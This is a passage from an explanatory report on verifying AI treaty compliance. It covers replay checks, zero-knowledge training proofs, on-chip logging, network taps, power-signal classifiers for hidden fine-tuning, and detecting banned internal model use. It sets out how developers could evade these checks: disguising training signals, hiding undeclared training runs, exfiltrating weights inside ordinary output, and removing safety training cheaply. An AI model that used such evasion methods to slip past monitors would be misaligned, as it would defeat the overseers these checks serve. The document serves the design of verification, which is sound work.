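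OVIG also reduces storage. In the example, one snapshot of the weights takes about 400 gigabytes, so keeping one for each of 500,000 steps would take 200 petabytes. OVIG can keep only the snapshots at the ends of 2,000-step intervals, which would take about 100 terabytes. Su and colleagues measured a 1,996-fold saving in storage on a small set of language-model experiments, with 14.3 per cent more computation than unverified training. But the verifier has to repeat a whole interval to check any part of it, so checking ten intervals would mean repeating 4 per cent of the declared run.

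OVIG was made for customers who pay an outside firm to adapt a model for them. The customer writes the procedure, an honest party sets the limit, and a committee with an honest majority checks the work, so the firm controls none of these steps. Under a treaty, the developer would both write the procedure and carry it out, and the verifier would have to set the limit on its own chips. OVIG also doesn't keep data private during a dispute, which few AI companies would accept.

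Any method that tolerates rounding will produce some false alarms. Su and colleagues saw honest work fail less than 0.5 per cent of the time when the training set-up stayed fixed. If each check independently had a 0.5 per cent false alarm rate, 300 checks of an honest developer would have a 78 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. A single mismatch would then be very weak evidence of a false report, and the verifier would have to look for more failures than rounding could explain.

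*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper for MIRI, treats this as a political problem too. The agreement will collapse if inspectors regard every technical fault as cheating, but the checks will not deter anyone if developers can dismiss every mismatch as a fault. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends with a finding of error or malice. A missing record would be simpler to judge, because a developer that cannot produce data matching its own hash has failed the check outright.

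### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data used. In principle this suits AI treaties well, since the verifier would not have to see the weights or trust software on the developer's machines.

Some proofs about a training run cover every update to the model. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the proofs of the separate steps can be combined into one certificate for the whole run. Other proofs establish only a property of the result, for example that a saved model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. Because these proofs cover only the result, the compute they require does not depend on the length of the training, but they also cannot show how much compute the developer used to train the model.

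Proving every update takes a lot of computation. *zkDL* (2023) presented what it describes as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training, for models with tens of millions of parameters. Later systems handle larger models by proving only fine-tuning that changes a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), Akgül, Borg and colleagues took 17 to 31 seconds to prove one such step, and anyone could then check the final proof in under 200 milliseconds. VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds per step for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving the 500,000 declared steps one after another would take about four years. That estimate is probably too low, because the model in the example is 15 times larger and its training changes all the weights.

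Existing proofs also replace the chips' rounded arithmetic with an exact substitute, so they certify a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think both problems come from how researchers have built these systems so far. In their design, the developer commits to its procedure, data and starting weights before training. It then publishes hashes of intermediate results while separate devices record the traffic between its machines. An auditor picks operations at random, and the developer proves only those, using the chips' real arithmetic.

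Each proof would also include a running total of FLOP. In the example, every step adds 1.92 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the developer would reach the cap after about 521,000 of its 1.25 million true steps and could not produce a valid proof for any later step.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model of 405 billion parameters, mainly because the chips would have to do arithmetic in a fixed order. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months from June 2026. The system does not exist, and they list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving the half of a training step that computes the gradients, for a model of at least a million parameters. They write that nobody has done this, presumably meaning with real chip arithmetic, since *zkDL* covered larger models with its exact substitute for that arithmetic. If this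 turns out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

Their design also leaves out reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Many leading models use mixture-of-experts. The first version would therefore suit the simplest large training runs, which might not be the kind a developer is doing.

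### Logs from inside the chips

Replay checks start from records that the developer supplies. A chip that logged its own work could provide more independent evidence by signing a certificate that states which code and data produced a set of weights. Secure boot, a security feature that allows a chip to start only with approved software, might prevent the developer from deleting certificates or switching off the logging. Baker and colleagues consider such logging the most precise method available, because every other method has to infer a chip's activity from outside.

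In the example, complete logs would contain the 12 trillion undeclared tokens. The verifier would not need to estimate the chips' efficiency at all.

A limited version of these certificates already exists as open-source software. The difficulty is making the chips secure enough to rely on. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the technology, and engineers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw once a chip has left the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on AI verification, adds that current systems offer little protection against someone with physical access to the chip and are generally unsuitable for training the largest models.

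Some of these objections matter less for a developer acting alone. In a treaty between rival states, a verifier has to worry that the chip designer is helping its own government cheat. A developer acting alone gets no such help from Nvidia, so if it buys Nvidia's chips, a verifier could give more weight to their security features. Google designs many of its own AI chips, so a verifier would have to worry that Google had designed them to help it cheat. In every case, the developer has the chips in its own building, where it can tamper with them for months.

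### Taps on the network

Verifiers could instead attach separate devices to the cables. Chips training a large model exchange data constantly, and a tap could log a random sample to compare with the declared work. A tap closer to the chips reveals more but is harder to build. Baker and colleagues note that the fastest links, between individual chips, use proprietary parts that manufacturers would have to redesign. Links between servers are easier to tap, but a device recording everything on them could still fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds. Nobody has yet worked out how to show from such samples that a cluster ran the declared program and nothing else.

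Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, place their taps where the data centre connects to the outside world. The device hashes everything that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer keeps the original data. Later the verifier picks hashes at random, and the developer must supply the matching data to a secure facility and show that its declared work explains that data. By the same sampling formula, 3,200 challenges would have a 96 per cent chance of catching a developer that had misreported one record in a thousand.

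These taps are meant to stop the results of forbidden training from leaving the building unnoticed. They would do that imperfectly, and they would not prevent the training itself. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days by hiding it in ordinary-looking AI output. Little could be hidden this way if a verifier could reproduce the output exactly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that makes exact reproduction possible at scale for a leading model, though the monitored company would also have to log in detail how it ran each job. Alternatively, a device could in principle add just enough noise to the model's calculations to wipe out the small variations that carry the hidden information.

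The device is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, far less than the data centres it would monitor. The site would also need guards and sensors to ensure that data could leave only through the tapped cables.

### The run that is missing from the record

For the developer in the example, hiding part of the training is simpler than forging anything. It can train on 8 trillion tokens, declare this stage accurately and submit the resulting model, then continue training a copy on the other 12 trillion tokens without declaring it. Every replay of the declared run will succeed, the running total will be correct, and a cryptographic proof will be valid, because the breach is in the second stage, which has no record to check.

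A valid record shows that a particular model came from a particular run, but it cannot rule out other runs. The 95 per cent chance of detection applies only to false steps within the record, not to runs the developer left out of it.

Requiring the company to use only models with a valid record would make the longer-trained copy less valuable, if the verifier could tell which model was in use. Otherwise, the verifier has to account for everything the chips did. Compute accounting would still show 21 unexplained days in this case. On-chip logs would reveal the second stretch of training directly if the developer could not disable them. Network taps would reveal it if the data the developer brought in or sent out didn't match its declared work.

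*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, looks for a way to check this without examining each job. It argues that serving users naturally has a property called compartmentalization and that training a leading model cannot have it. If so, a data centre could show that it had not trained such a model by showing that all its work was compartmentalized, without revealing what the work was. This could suit a site that claims only to serve customers, but not a developer's research sites, which legitimately train models every day.

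Cankaya argues that knowing a developer's total compute, or how it is split between training and other uses, is not enough to judge whether the developer is obeying the rules, and wants evidence that can identify every pass of data through a model. Until that evidence is available, the verifier has to rely on totals with wide margins of error. Those totals might reveal 21 unaccounted-for days on 20,000 chips, but a week of fine-tuning on 200 of the chips would use only about 0.02 per cent of the time available on all 20,000 in a year.

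## Can outsiders detect secret fine-tuning?

A week of fine-tuning on 200 chips would use less compute than the margin of error in a developer's yearly total, so a verifier would be more likely to detect it while it is happening. One way to do this is workload classification, which uses outside signals, such as electric current, to infer whether a chip is training a model, running one or doing something else. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) described this as a task for cloud companies, which would sort their customers' AI work into training, "enhancement" (such as fine-tuning) and deployment. In 2026 several researchers tested how well workload classification works when the operator of the chips wants to hide what they are being used for.

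### What a treaty might forbid

Developers usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can undo this. A developer could also teach a model about weapons, or keep improving a model that had already used all the compute a treaty allows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the removal of safeguards and training for harmful uses among the dangers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The developer of a closed model can do the same because it also has the weights.

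*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from MIRI that counts fine-tuning as training. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller runs would need no approval. The limit is lower for existing models because, by mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of their weights were public. States could not stop people from using those models, but they could try to prevent large modifications.

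These limits allow a good deal of fine-tuning. By the formula in the previous section, a model with 200 billion parameters needs 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP for each token of training. Its developer could fine-tune it on about 8 billion tokens, the text of tens of thousands of books, without seeking approval. Running 200 chips for a week, at the same speed per chip as before, would use 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. That would need approval, but it is only about half the banned amount.

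Removing safeguards takes far less compute. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of compute. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, $200 buys 100 chip-hours, or roughly 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about one seventieth of the amount that would need approval under the draft treaty. To prevent this, a treaty would have to forbid training for this purpose, however little compute it used.

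### What fine-tuning does to a chip

In full fine-tuning, the developer adjusts all of a model's weights. Adapter-based fine-tuning trains only a small add-on. The best-known version is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices, and LoRA replaces a matrix *W* with

*W* + *BA*,

where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains 67 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, they contain 262,144 numbers between them, about 0.4 per cent as many, and these are the only ones that change.

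Adapters also need less hardware. Full fine-tuning commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to hold the weights, gradients and the optimiser's running figures. The 200-billion-parameter model would therefore need 3.2 terabytes, which takes at least 23 Nvidia H200 chips to hold. Training an adapter takes little more memory than the 400 gigabytes occupied by the original weights, so one server with eight H200s could be enough.

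Fine-tuning requires chips to do computations that running a model does not. Running a model takes only a forward pass, which makes the prediction. Fine-tuning adds a backward pass, which computes the gradients, and then an optimiser update, which changes the weights.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) say in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the update is the easiest part of fine-tuning to recognise. The chip probably spends most of the update moving numbers in and out of memory, so it does less arithmetic and its power use drops briefly but deeply. LoRA updates far fewer numbers, so the drop is shorter and harder to spot.

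### Three experiments

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect training from readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. They took nine readings a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU (the most common kind of AI chip), from a laptop model to the latest data-centre hardware. Training accounted for 867 of the runs, and in almost half of those the researchers had tried to disguise it. A classifier that combined the votes of 400 decision trees told training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It mistook about 3 per cent of the other work for training.

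The classifier did especially well on training spread over several chips, catching at least 99.6 per cent of it, because the chips also have to exchange data in recognisable ways. This is encouraging for a verifier, since leading models are too large for a single chip, but the experiments used at most eight chips at a time.

The readings also pass through software that the developer controls. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out that current GPUs cannot record their use in a tamper-evident way, and that someone with full control of the host computer can forge or suppress the readings. Rahman and Tajdari accept this. Their result would hold for a treaty only if the hardware protected the readings and the channel that carries them to the verifier.

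Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the problem by measuring from outside. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. These covered 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, both running and training, and 25 non-AI tasks. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, running and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. It did almost as well when they kept only one in 256 measurements, so a verifier might be able to use much cheaper equipment.

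Both classifiers learn from examples of training, so they may fail on kinds of training missing from those examples. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested an alternative proposed by Scher and Thiergart: record what permitted work looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200, using a model with only 168 million parameters. The detector was trained on recordings of the chip idling, processing prompts and generating answers. It then checked the current in five-second windows, starting a new one every second, and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows looked unlike the recordings.

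Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, within the test day's declared work. The detector caught all of them. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the training began, presumably because of an earlier episode. In the other 141, the median delay before detection was 3.0 seconds. During 8.8 hours of honest declared work, the detector raised one alarm.

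This method needs thorough recordings. When Kimpson left prompt-reading out of them, the detector flagged all prompt-reading as suspicious. When the recordings came from a single day, it raised false alarms on 29 per cent of ordinary answer generation on other days. A verifier would have to supervise the recording, repeat it on several days and occasionally run known training to check that the alarm still works. That is manageable for one small model, but a large company serves many models to users whose demands change constantly, and Kimpson did not test how quickly the amount of recording would grow.

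In the hardest cases, disguise lowered detection to 43 per cent in Rahman and Tajdari's tests and to between 48 and 88 per cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's. Gargiulo and Kulp restored detection to at least 98 per cent by adding a rule. Their disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. A developer could probably tolerate that delay in a job that takes a week, though it might ruin a training run that takes months.

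A real developer would be harder to catch than the opponents in most of these tests. Kimpson's disguises did not adapt to the detector, and Gargiulo and Kulp describe theirs as only an initial set. Rahman and Tajdari improved the disguises and the classifier in turn over five rounds, but a leading AI company could assign many more engineers to the problem. All three studies also used Nvidia chips, so nobody has shown that the results carry over to Google's own chips.

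### Eleven thousand false alarms an hour

One false alarm in 8.8 hours, or 0.113 an hour, is a good result for a single chip, but 100,000 chips with the same rate would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. If an inspector needed ten minutes to deal with each, about 1,900 inspectors would have to be working at any given moment. The whole site would have only one false alarm a day if each chip raised one about every 274 years.

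The true rate could be much higher or lower, because the detector monitored so little honest work. The table shows the highest hourly rates consistent with Kimpson's recordings (95 per cent upper bounds).

| Declared work | Hours tested | False alarms | Upper bound per chip | Same rate on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 8.35 | 1 | 0.6 an hour | 60,000 an hour |
| Generating answers | 0.475 | 0 | 6.3 an hour | 630,000 an hour |

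The detector raised its only alarm while the chip was idle. Its behavior while a chip is serving users matters more, but Kimpson's test day included less than half an hour of serving users.

The other methods have the same difficulty. With a false-positive rate of 3 per cent, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would flag about 3,000 of 100,000 honest chips in every round of checks. Making a classifier better at detecting disguised training can also make it flag more honest work. Kimpson rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their data and tested them on the new recordings. The ordinary version wrongly labelled 2.4 per cent of prompt-reading as training, while the version also trained on disguised examples wrongly labelled all of it. The recording equipment differed, so this is not a fair test of their accuracy, but a verifier would face similar differences between sites.

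#### Pooling the signals

A verifier can look for alarms from many chips at once. Fine-tuning on 200 chips should make all of them look unfamiliar at about the same time, whereas false alarms should be scattered. At Kimpson's rate, 200 honest chips would raise about two false alarms in five minutes. If the verifier investigates only when at least 20 of the 200 raise an alarm within five minutes, and false alarms are independent, a site with 500 such groups would trigger an investigation by chance less than once in 100,000 years.

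False alarms on different chips are unlikely to be fully independent. Kimpson's detector flagged 9 per cent of the idle recordings from one day but only 0.1 per cent of those from the day before, so something about an idle chip can change overnight. If a change in temperature or a software update affected a whole building, hundreds of chips that weren't fine-tuning anything might raise an alarm together. A rule that requires 20 alarms at once would also miss an adapter trained on a single server, which has only eight chips.

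A single meter can also measure a whole building's power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that looks for signs of training in these readings. Chips in a large training run calculate together and then exchange results together, roughly once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. The program follows this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, an honest site checked every five minutes, or 288 times a day, would produce about three false alarms a day.

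To reduce this, they combine the evidence from successive periods. Each period receives a value *p*, roughly the share of periods without a large training run that would look at least as suspicious, which they convert into the factor

1 / (2√*p*).

The program multiplies these factors and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A period with a *p* of 0.01 contributes a factor of 5, so five in a row give 3,125 and set off the alarm. An unremarkable period with a *p* of 0.5 contributes about 0.7, which lowers the product. In simulations, 3 of 2,000 honest sites set off an alarm within a day. Even against the most effective disguise the researchers tried, the method caught 87 per cent of training runs within a day.

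The method is designed to ignore small jobs. In the simulations, the main job accounts for 90 per cent of the power used for AI, and four small fine-tuning jobs share 5 per cent as part of the normal background. Each of those jobs therefore uses 1.25 per cent, slightly more than 200 chips would use in a data centre of 20,000. Adding up the building's energy use would not help much either. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power draw alone puts only a weak limit on hidden computation unless the verifier can also re-run the declared work.

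The verifier therefore has to watch individual chips to catch small breaches. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that a regime that monitors every chip individually does not become weaker just because a breach needs less compute, although enforcement becomes more expensive. The signal from each chip does not weaken, because a chip that is fine-tuning a model looks much the same whether it runs alongside seven other chips or 7,000. But a breach on fewer chips is harder to distinguish from false alarms. This kind of monitoring is also not yet standard in treaty proposals. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include measurements from outside the chip.

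#### Following up an alarm

Automatic checks would have to resolve most alarms. The verifier could look up what the chip was supposed to be doing and run a replay check on that work. If this resolved 999 out of every 1,000 false alarms, inspectors would still have about 270 a day to investigate.

Inspectors could also investigate a random 1 per cent of the original alarms, or a little over 110 an hour. If a forbidden job set off one alarm on each chip it used, they would have an 87 per cent chance of investigating at least one alarm from a job on 200 chips, but only an 8 per cent chance for a job on eight chips.

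Alternatively, the verifier could ignore short alarms. Kimpson's false alarm lasted less than a minute, so requiring alarms to last ten minutes would have removed it. The same rule would have missed all 188 hidden episodes, unless several had run together into one long alarm. Missing short episodes might be acceptable if a useful amount of fine-tuning takes days, but less so if $200 of compute is enough.

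If an alarm remains unexplained, Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier first ask for clarification, then carry out a focused investigation and demand more intrusive checks on part of the site. After that, the verifier could require some chips to be shut down temporarily or impose partial penalties. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is stricter, requiring chips to be switched off if the available methods cannot provide enough assurance that they are not doing forbidden work. With the methods tested so far, inspectors who applied this clause literally might have to close many data centres that follow the rules.

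### Was the training forbidden?

Even a correct alarm may have an innocent explanation. Kimpson's detector raises an alarm at any work that does not resemble the recordings, and the alarm was on 99.8 per cent of the time when the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. It also went off during a training run that discarded every update, so the model never changed. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an "anomaly" in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but does not establish a breach.

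The classifiers that recognise training directly cannot identify its purpose, because a chip does practically the same arithmetic on a batch of pathogen sequences as on an equally long batch of customer emails. Rahman and Tajdari consider this an advantage, because their method reveals nothing about a company's data or weights. That would make monitoring easier for developers to accept, but it also means that better accuracy would not help enforce a ban on particular kinds of data. Physical signals can sometimes expose content. Gargiulo and Kulp mention research that reconstructed users' text from the activity of mixture-of-experts models, but a verifier that relied on this would also be reading private conversations.

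Treaty rules could make the purpose of a training job less important. If a treaty restricted a data centre to serving users, any training there would be a breach, whatever data it used. Kimpson suggests a broader rule under which the operator must declare every kind of work and anything undeclared counts as an anomaly. A company could then be penalised for hiding a fine-tuning job even if nobody could prove its purpose. Scher and colleagues also suggest connecting the chips at serving sites with slow cables, because training, at least with the methods of 2025, needs much faster connections than running a model. Slow cables would probably do little against fine-tuning that fits on one server.

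These detection methods work poorly at a research site, where engineers fine-tune models every day. A developer could declare a forbidden job as training for a customer-service model, and the electrical current would match the declaration. The verifier would have to use replay checks and examine the training data. Some permitted jobs may even be technically identical to forbidden ones. For example, the draft treaty allows exceptions for safety evaluations, and a safety team may have good reason to remove a model's refusals to find out what it can do without them.

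#### Testing the model

If inspectors can obtain the fine-tuned model, they can compare it with the approved version. They could give both versions requests that the model is supposed to refuse, or questions about weapons that it should not be able to answer. A marked difference would be much better evidence of a forbidden purpose than any measurement of electric current. Continued training beyond a compute cap would be harder to show, since the improvement might be small.

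The tests could run inside the protected technology that Baker and colleagues propose for declarations, so the developer would not have to hand over its weights. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted existing versions with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, but these versions have the same kind of security weaknesses as on-chip logs.

If a model failed a test, its developer could plausibly deny having meant to remove its safeguards, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken them too, according to research summarised in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. A pass would be even weaker evidence. Scher and Thiergart think that current tests cannot measure how a model tends to behave and are unlikely to work against a country that is trying to deceive the verifier. A large company might be just as difficult to test.

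The inspectors would also have to find the right model. Under the draft treaty, developers must provide copies on request when a run is large enough to need approval, but nobody can request the result of a run they don't know about. An adapter 0.4 per cent the size of the 200-billion-parameter model would take up about 1.6 gigabytes, less than many films. An alarm would at least point inspectors to a particular server and time, so they could ask for that machine's files and records instead of searching the whole company.

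## How would anyone know that a banned model is in use inside the company?

Banned internal deployment means using a model for the company's own coding, research or operations when an agreement forbids its use or does not yet allow it, perhaps because the model is still waiting for a safety test. Workload classification, which looks for hidden training, does little to detect this breach because the company is running a banned model rather than training one.

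### A model without customers

When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers test it and competitors compare it with their own. Internal deployment produces none of these signals, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them.

An unreleased model on a company's servers is not suspicious in itself, because developers normally use new models in private first. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic was using an early version of its Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026).

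This private use can be very valuable. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, as saying that the Astra model was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release. Sottiaux said it had raised productivity so much that some products would ship about six months early. A competitor might notice products arriving ahead of schedule, but new staff or better planning could explain that too.

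Electrical measurements would not help much. For research, developers often keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request. Such a version can have the same size and structure as the approved model and differ only in its weights. The chips then do practically the same operations in the same order, so a current probe would detect very little difference. A banned model of a different size might produce an unfamiliar pattern, but the verifier would need good recordings of every permitted model to recognise it.

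The agreement would also have to let the company run the banned model sometimes, since testing a model for safety requires running it. If an engineer asked the model to repair the software used for those tests, the request could count as testing or as ordinary engineering work, and the chips would behave the same way in either case.

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* proposes a simpler rule that would let companies use only publicly released models for their own research and development. Inspectors would no longer have to check whether a particular unreleased model was permitted, because none would be. They would still have to find out which model the research teams were using.

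### What existing laws require

The closest existing rules require companies to manage and report on the risks of using models internally, but they do not ban such use. California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December. In the EU, companies can sign a Code of Practice that explains how to comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

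The table follows Kwon and Casper's reading of the texts in January 2026 and Delaney and colleagues' reading in April.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, including a review before "extensive" use, which the law does not define | Yes, in nearly the same words, for models with a link to New York | Probably, but nobody has tested this |
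| Regular reports | Confidential risk summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule | The same | Overall safety framework, plus a detailed report for each model placed on the market |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these rules: unclear scope, one-off assessments of systems that keep changing, and regulators' lack of information.

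#### Unclear scope

In California and New York, a company must review its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company. The word could refer to the number of users, the amount of computation or how much the company relies on the results. A developer could therefore call several months of daily use an experiment. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), California's government still has choices to make about implementing SB 53. Defining "extensively" could be one of them.

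The European rules are more ambiguous. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, except those built solely for scientific research. It also treats a model as placed on the market once its developer has built it into such a system. Kwon and Casper think most working internal models would come under the rules this way. But they also expect that, for a purely internal system, regulators would mainly receive the company's general safety framework, because detailed reports are required only for models on the market. These two views seem to conflict. Until a regulator or court settles the question, a company has an obvious reason to prefer the reading that requires less reporting.

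#### Models that keep changing

A company might assess a model in January, then spend February fine-tuning it on internal code and connecting it to more tools. By March the model could be considerably more capable, even though no single change was large enough to require a new report. Under all three sets of rules, the company largely decides which changes are large enough.

The same problem would make a ban harder to write. If an agreement approved one exact set of weights, even a trivial update would create an unapproved model. If it also approved later versions, a developer could gradually turn a permitted model into one that would have failed the test.

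#### Regulators' lack of information

Regulators cannot ask for documents about a model they do not know exists. New York partly solves this by making large developers register, but the register lists companies, not their internal models. In Congress, the proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and weights. It would also ban developers from deploying a model without complying, but only when the model leaves their custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a very capable internal model for years in breach of the bill. Officials would have no way to detect it unless an insider reported it or the company released the model.

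Incident reports would not reveal a banned model that is only writing good code, because that causes no incident. Companies submit quarterly summaries under the California and New York laws whether or not anything has gone wrong, but these contain the company's conclusions without the underlying test data, and neither law provides a way to check them.

### What two papers want companies to disclose

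Two groups proposed more detailed reports in 2026. One proposal, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), would have a developer report what its internal models can do, what it uses them for, how it guards against accidents and who may use them. The reports would also cover models available outside the company if staff use them for sensitive work such as training other models. This is a sensible choice for a treaty too, because if a rule covered only models used exclusively inside the company, a developer could avoid it by giving one outside customer access.

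Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues give priority to four disclosures:

- which worrying behaviours the company looks for, and how it would respond to them;
- how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones;
- what safeguards it uses;
- what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how.

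A regulator could learn a good deal from the items on the priority list about whether the company is careful. Someone looking for a banned model would learn more from an item that was left off the list, the share of the company's internal computation that goes to internal models. But that figure would be an average for the month before the report, so a model used only in the first month of a quarter would not affect it. Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how many internal deployments were active and how long each had lasted. They judged this less important, though it might be the most important question for a treaty.

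Delaney and colleagues ask for more of the numbers an inspector could compare. Under their proposal, a company would report how many employees can use a model, fine-tune it or reach its weights, how many can use versions with weaker safeguards, and whether the company logs every interaction. It would also report how its spending on AI models for research compares with the salaries of its human researchers. It would send details that could help a malicious employee, such as its access controls, to the regulator in a confidential annex.

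The company would have to report again within 14 days if a riskier model, or a change in how it used a model, undermined its previous argument that internal use was safe. Otherwise it would report quarterly. This timetable is reasonable for managing risk, but a company could use a banned model for two weeks and stop before the report was due.

Both proposals rely on the company to tell the truth. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders could find the reports hard to verify, but argue that developers have little reason to mislead, because regulators could later use the written record against them. This argument is weaker under a treaty, where honestly reporting a banned model would mean admitting a breach. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded the general problem in a September 2026 essay, writing that even in reports hundreds of pages long, "we are still the ones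 choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Detailed reports could still make lying harder, because their figures have to agree with one another. If a company says that 50 people can use an unreleased model, its records should not show as much use as 500 people would generate.

### Where did the other 300 billion tokens go?

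A verifier could also compare a company's total capacity with the use it can explain. Suppose a developer's servers could produce 1 trillion tokens a day, and customer records account for 700 billion. The remaining 300 billion need another explanation.

There may be several innocent explanations. A company needs enough servers for its busiest hour, so many will be idle at night. Staff also test models and use approved ones for their own work, and this use can be heavy. Liberty cites OpenAI's figures for mid-August 2026, when the company's median researcher used more than $600 of AI output a day at customer prices. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, $600 buys 60 million tokens. Five thousand employees each using that much would account for all 300 billion tokens a day.

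In the illustration below, every figure is invented except the rate of staff use, which comes from that estimate.

| Use | Tokens a day |
|---|---|
| Customers | 700 billion |
| Idle capacity | 150 billion |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | 30 billion |
| 1,500 staff using approved models | 90 billion |
| Still unexplained | 30 billion |

The last 30 billion tokens could come from 500 employees using a banned model, or equally from a 3 per cent error in the estimate of capacity. Nobody can estimate capacity that precisely, because the number of tokens a chip can produce depends on the size of the model, the length of the requests and how many the chip handles at once. With a 10 per cent margin of error, true capacity could be between 900 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens, and the original gap between 200 and 400 billion.

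The other rows also need checking. Electricity meters could help check the idle capacity row, because an idle chip uses less power than a busy one. But they could not show whether the 90 billion tokens attributed to staff came from approved models. A company could hide a banned model by reporting its output in that row, and the table would still add up.

A large gap is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of a breach. Investigators could ask for the logs of particular servers, find out which teams used them and compare the answers with the company's earlier reports. The case for investigating would be stronger if the gap appeared in the same week a model failed its safety test.

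### Ten engineers and a banned model

The calculation is much less useful when only a few people use the model. Ten engineers using 60 million tokens a day each would need 600 million in total. If the company has 20,000 chips that can each produce 50 million tokens a day, the engineers would need 12 of them, or 0.06 per cent of capacity.

Use on this scale is far smaller than what Baker and colleagues designed their verification scheme to detect, so power meters and staff reports could both miss it. Whistleblower programmes are less likely to work when the accomplices are few and loyal, and interviews are less likely to work when they are good liars. A company with ten carefully chosen engineers would have a reasonable chance of avoiding detection by either method.

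AI also allows a small group to do more work without adding witnesses. Liberty reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research staff were, by the company's own measure, getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human work. At that rate, ten engineers would have the output of 31 additional workers without adding anyone who could talk to an inspector. This comparison is rough because a day of an agent's work may not be worth a day of a skilled researcher's. But a company that secretly used a banned model for research would need fewer people than one that hid a human-staffed programme of the same size.

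On-chip logs could identify the weights each chip had loaded, and network taps might detect them being sent to the server, but neither method is ready.

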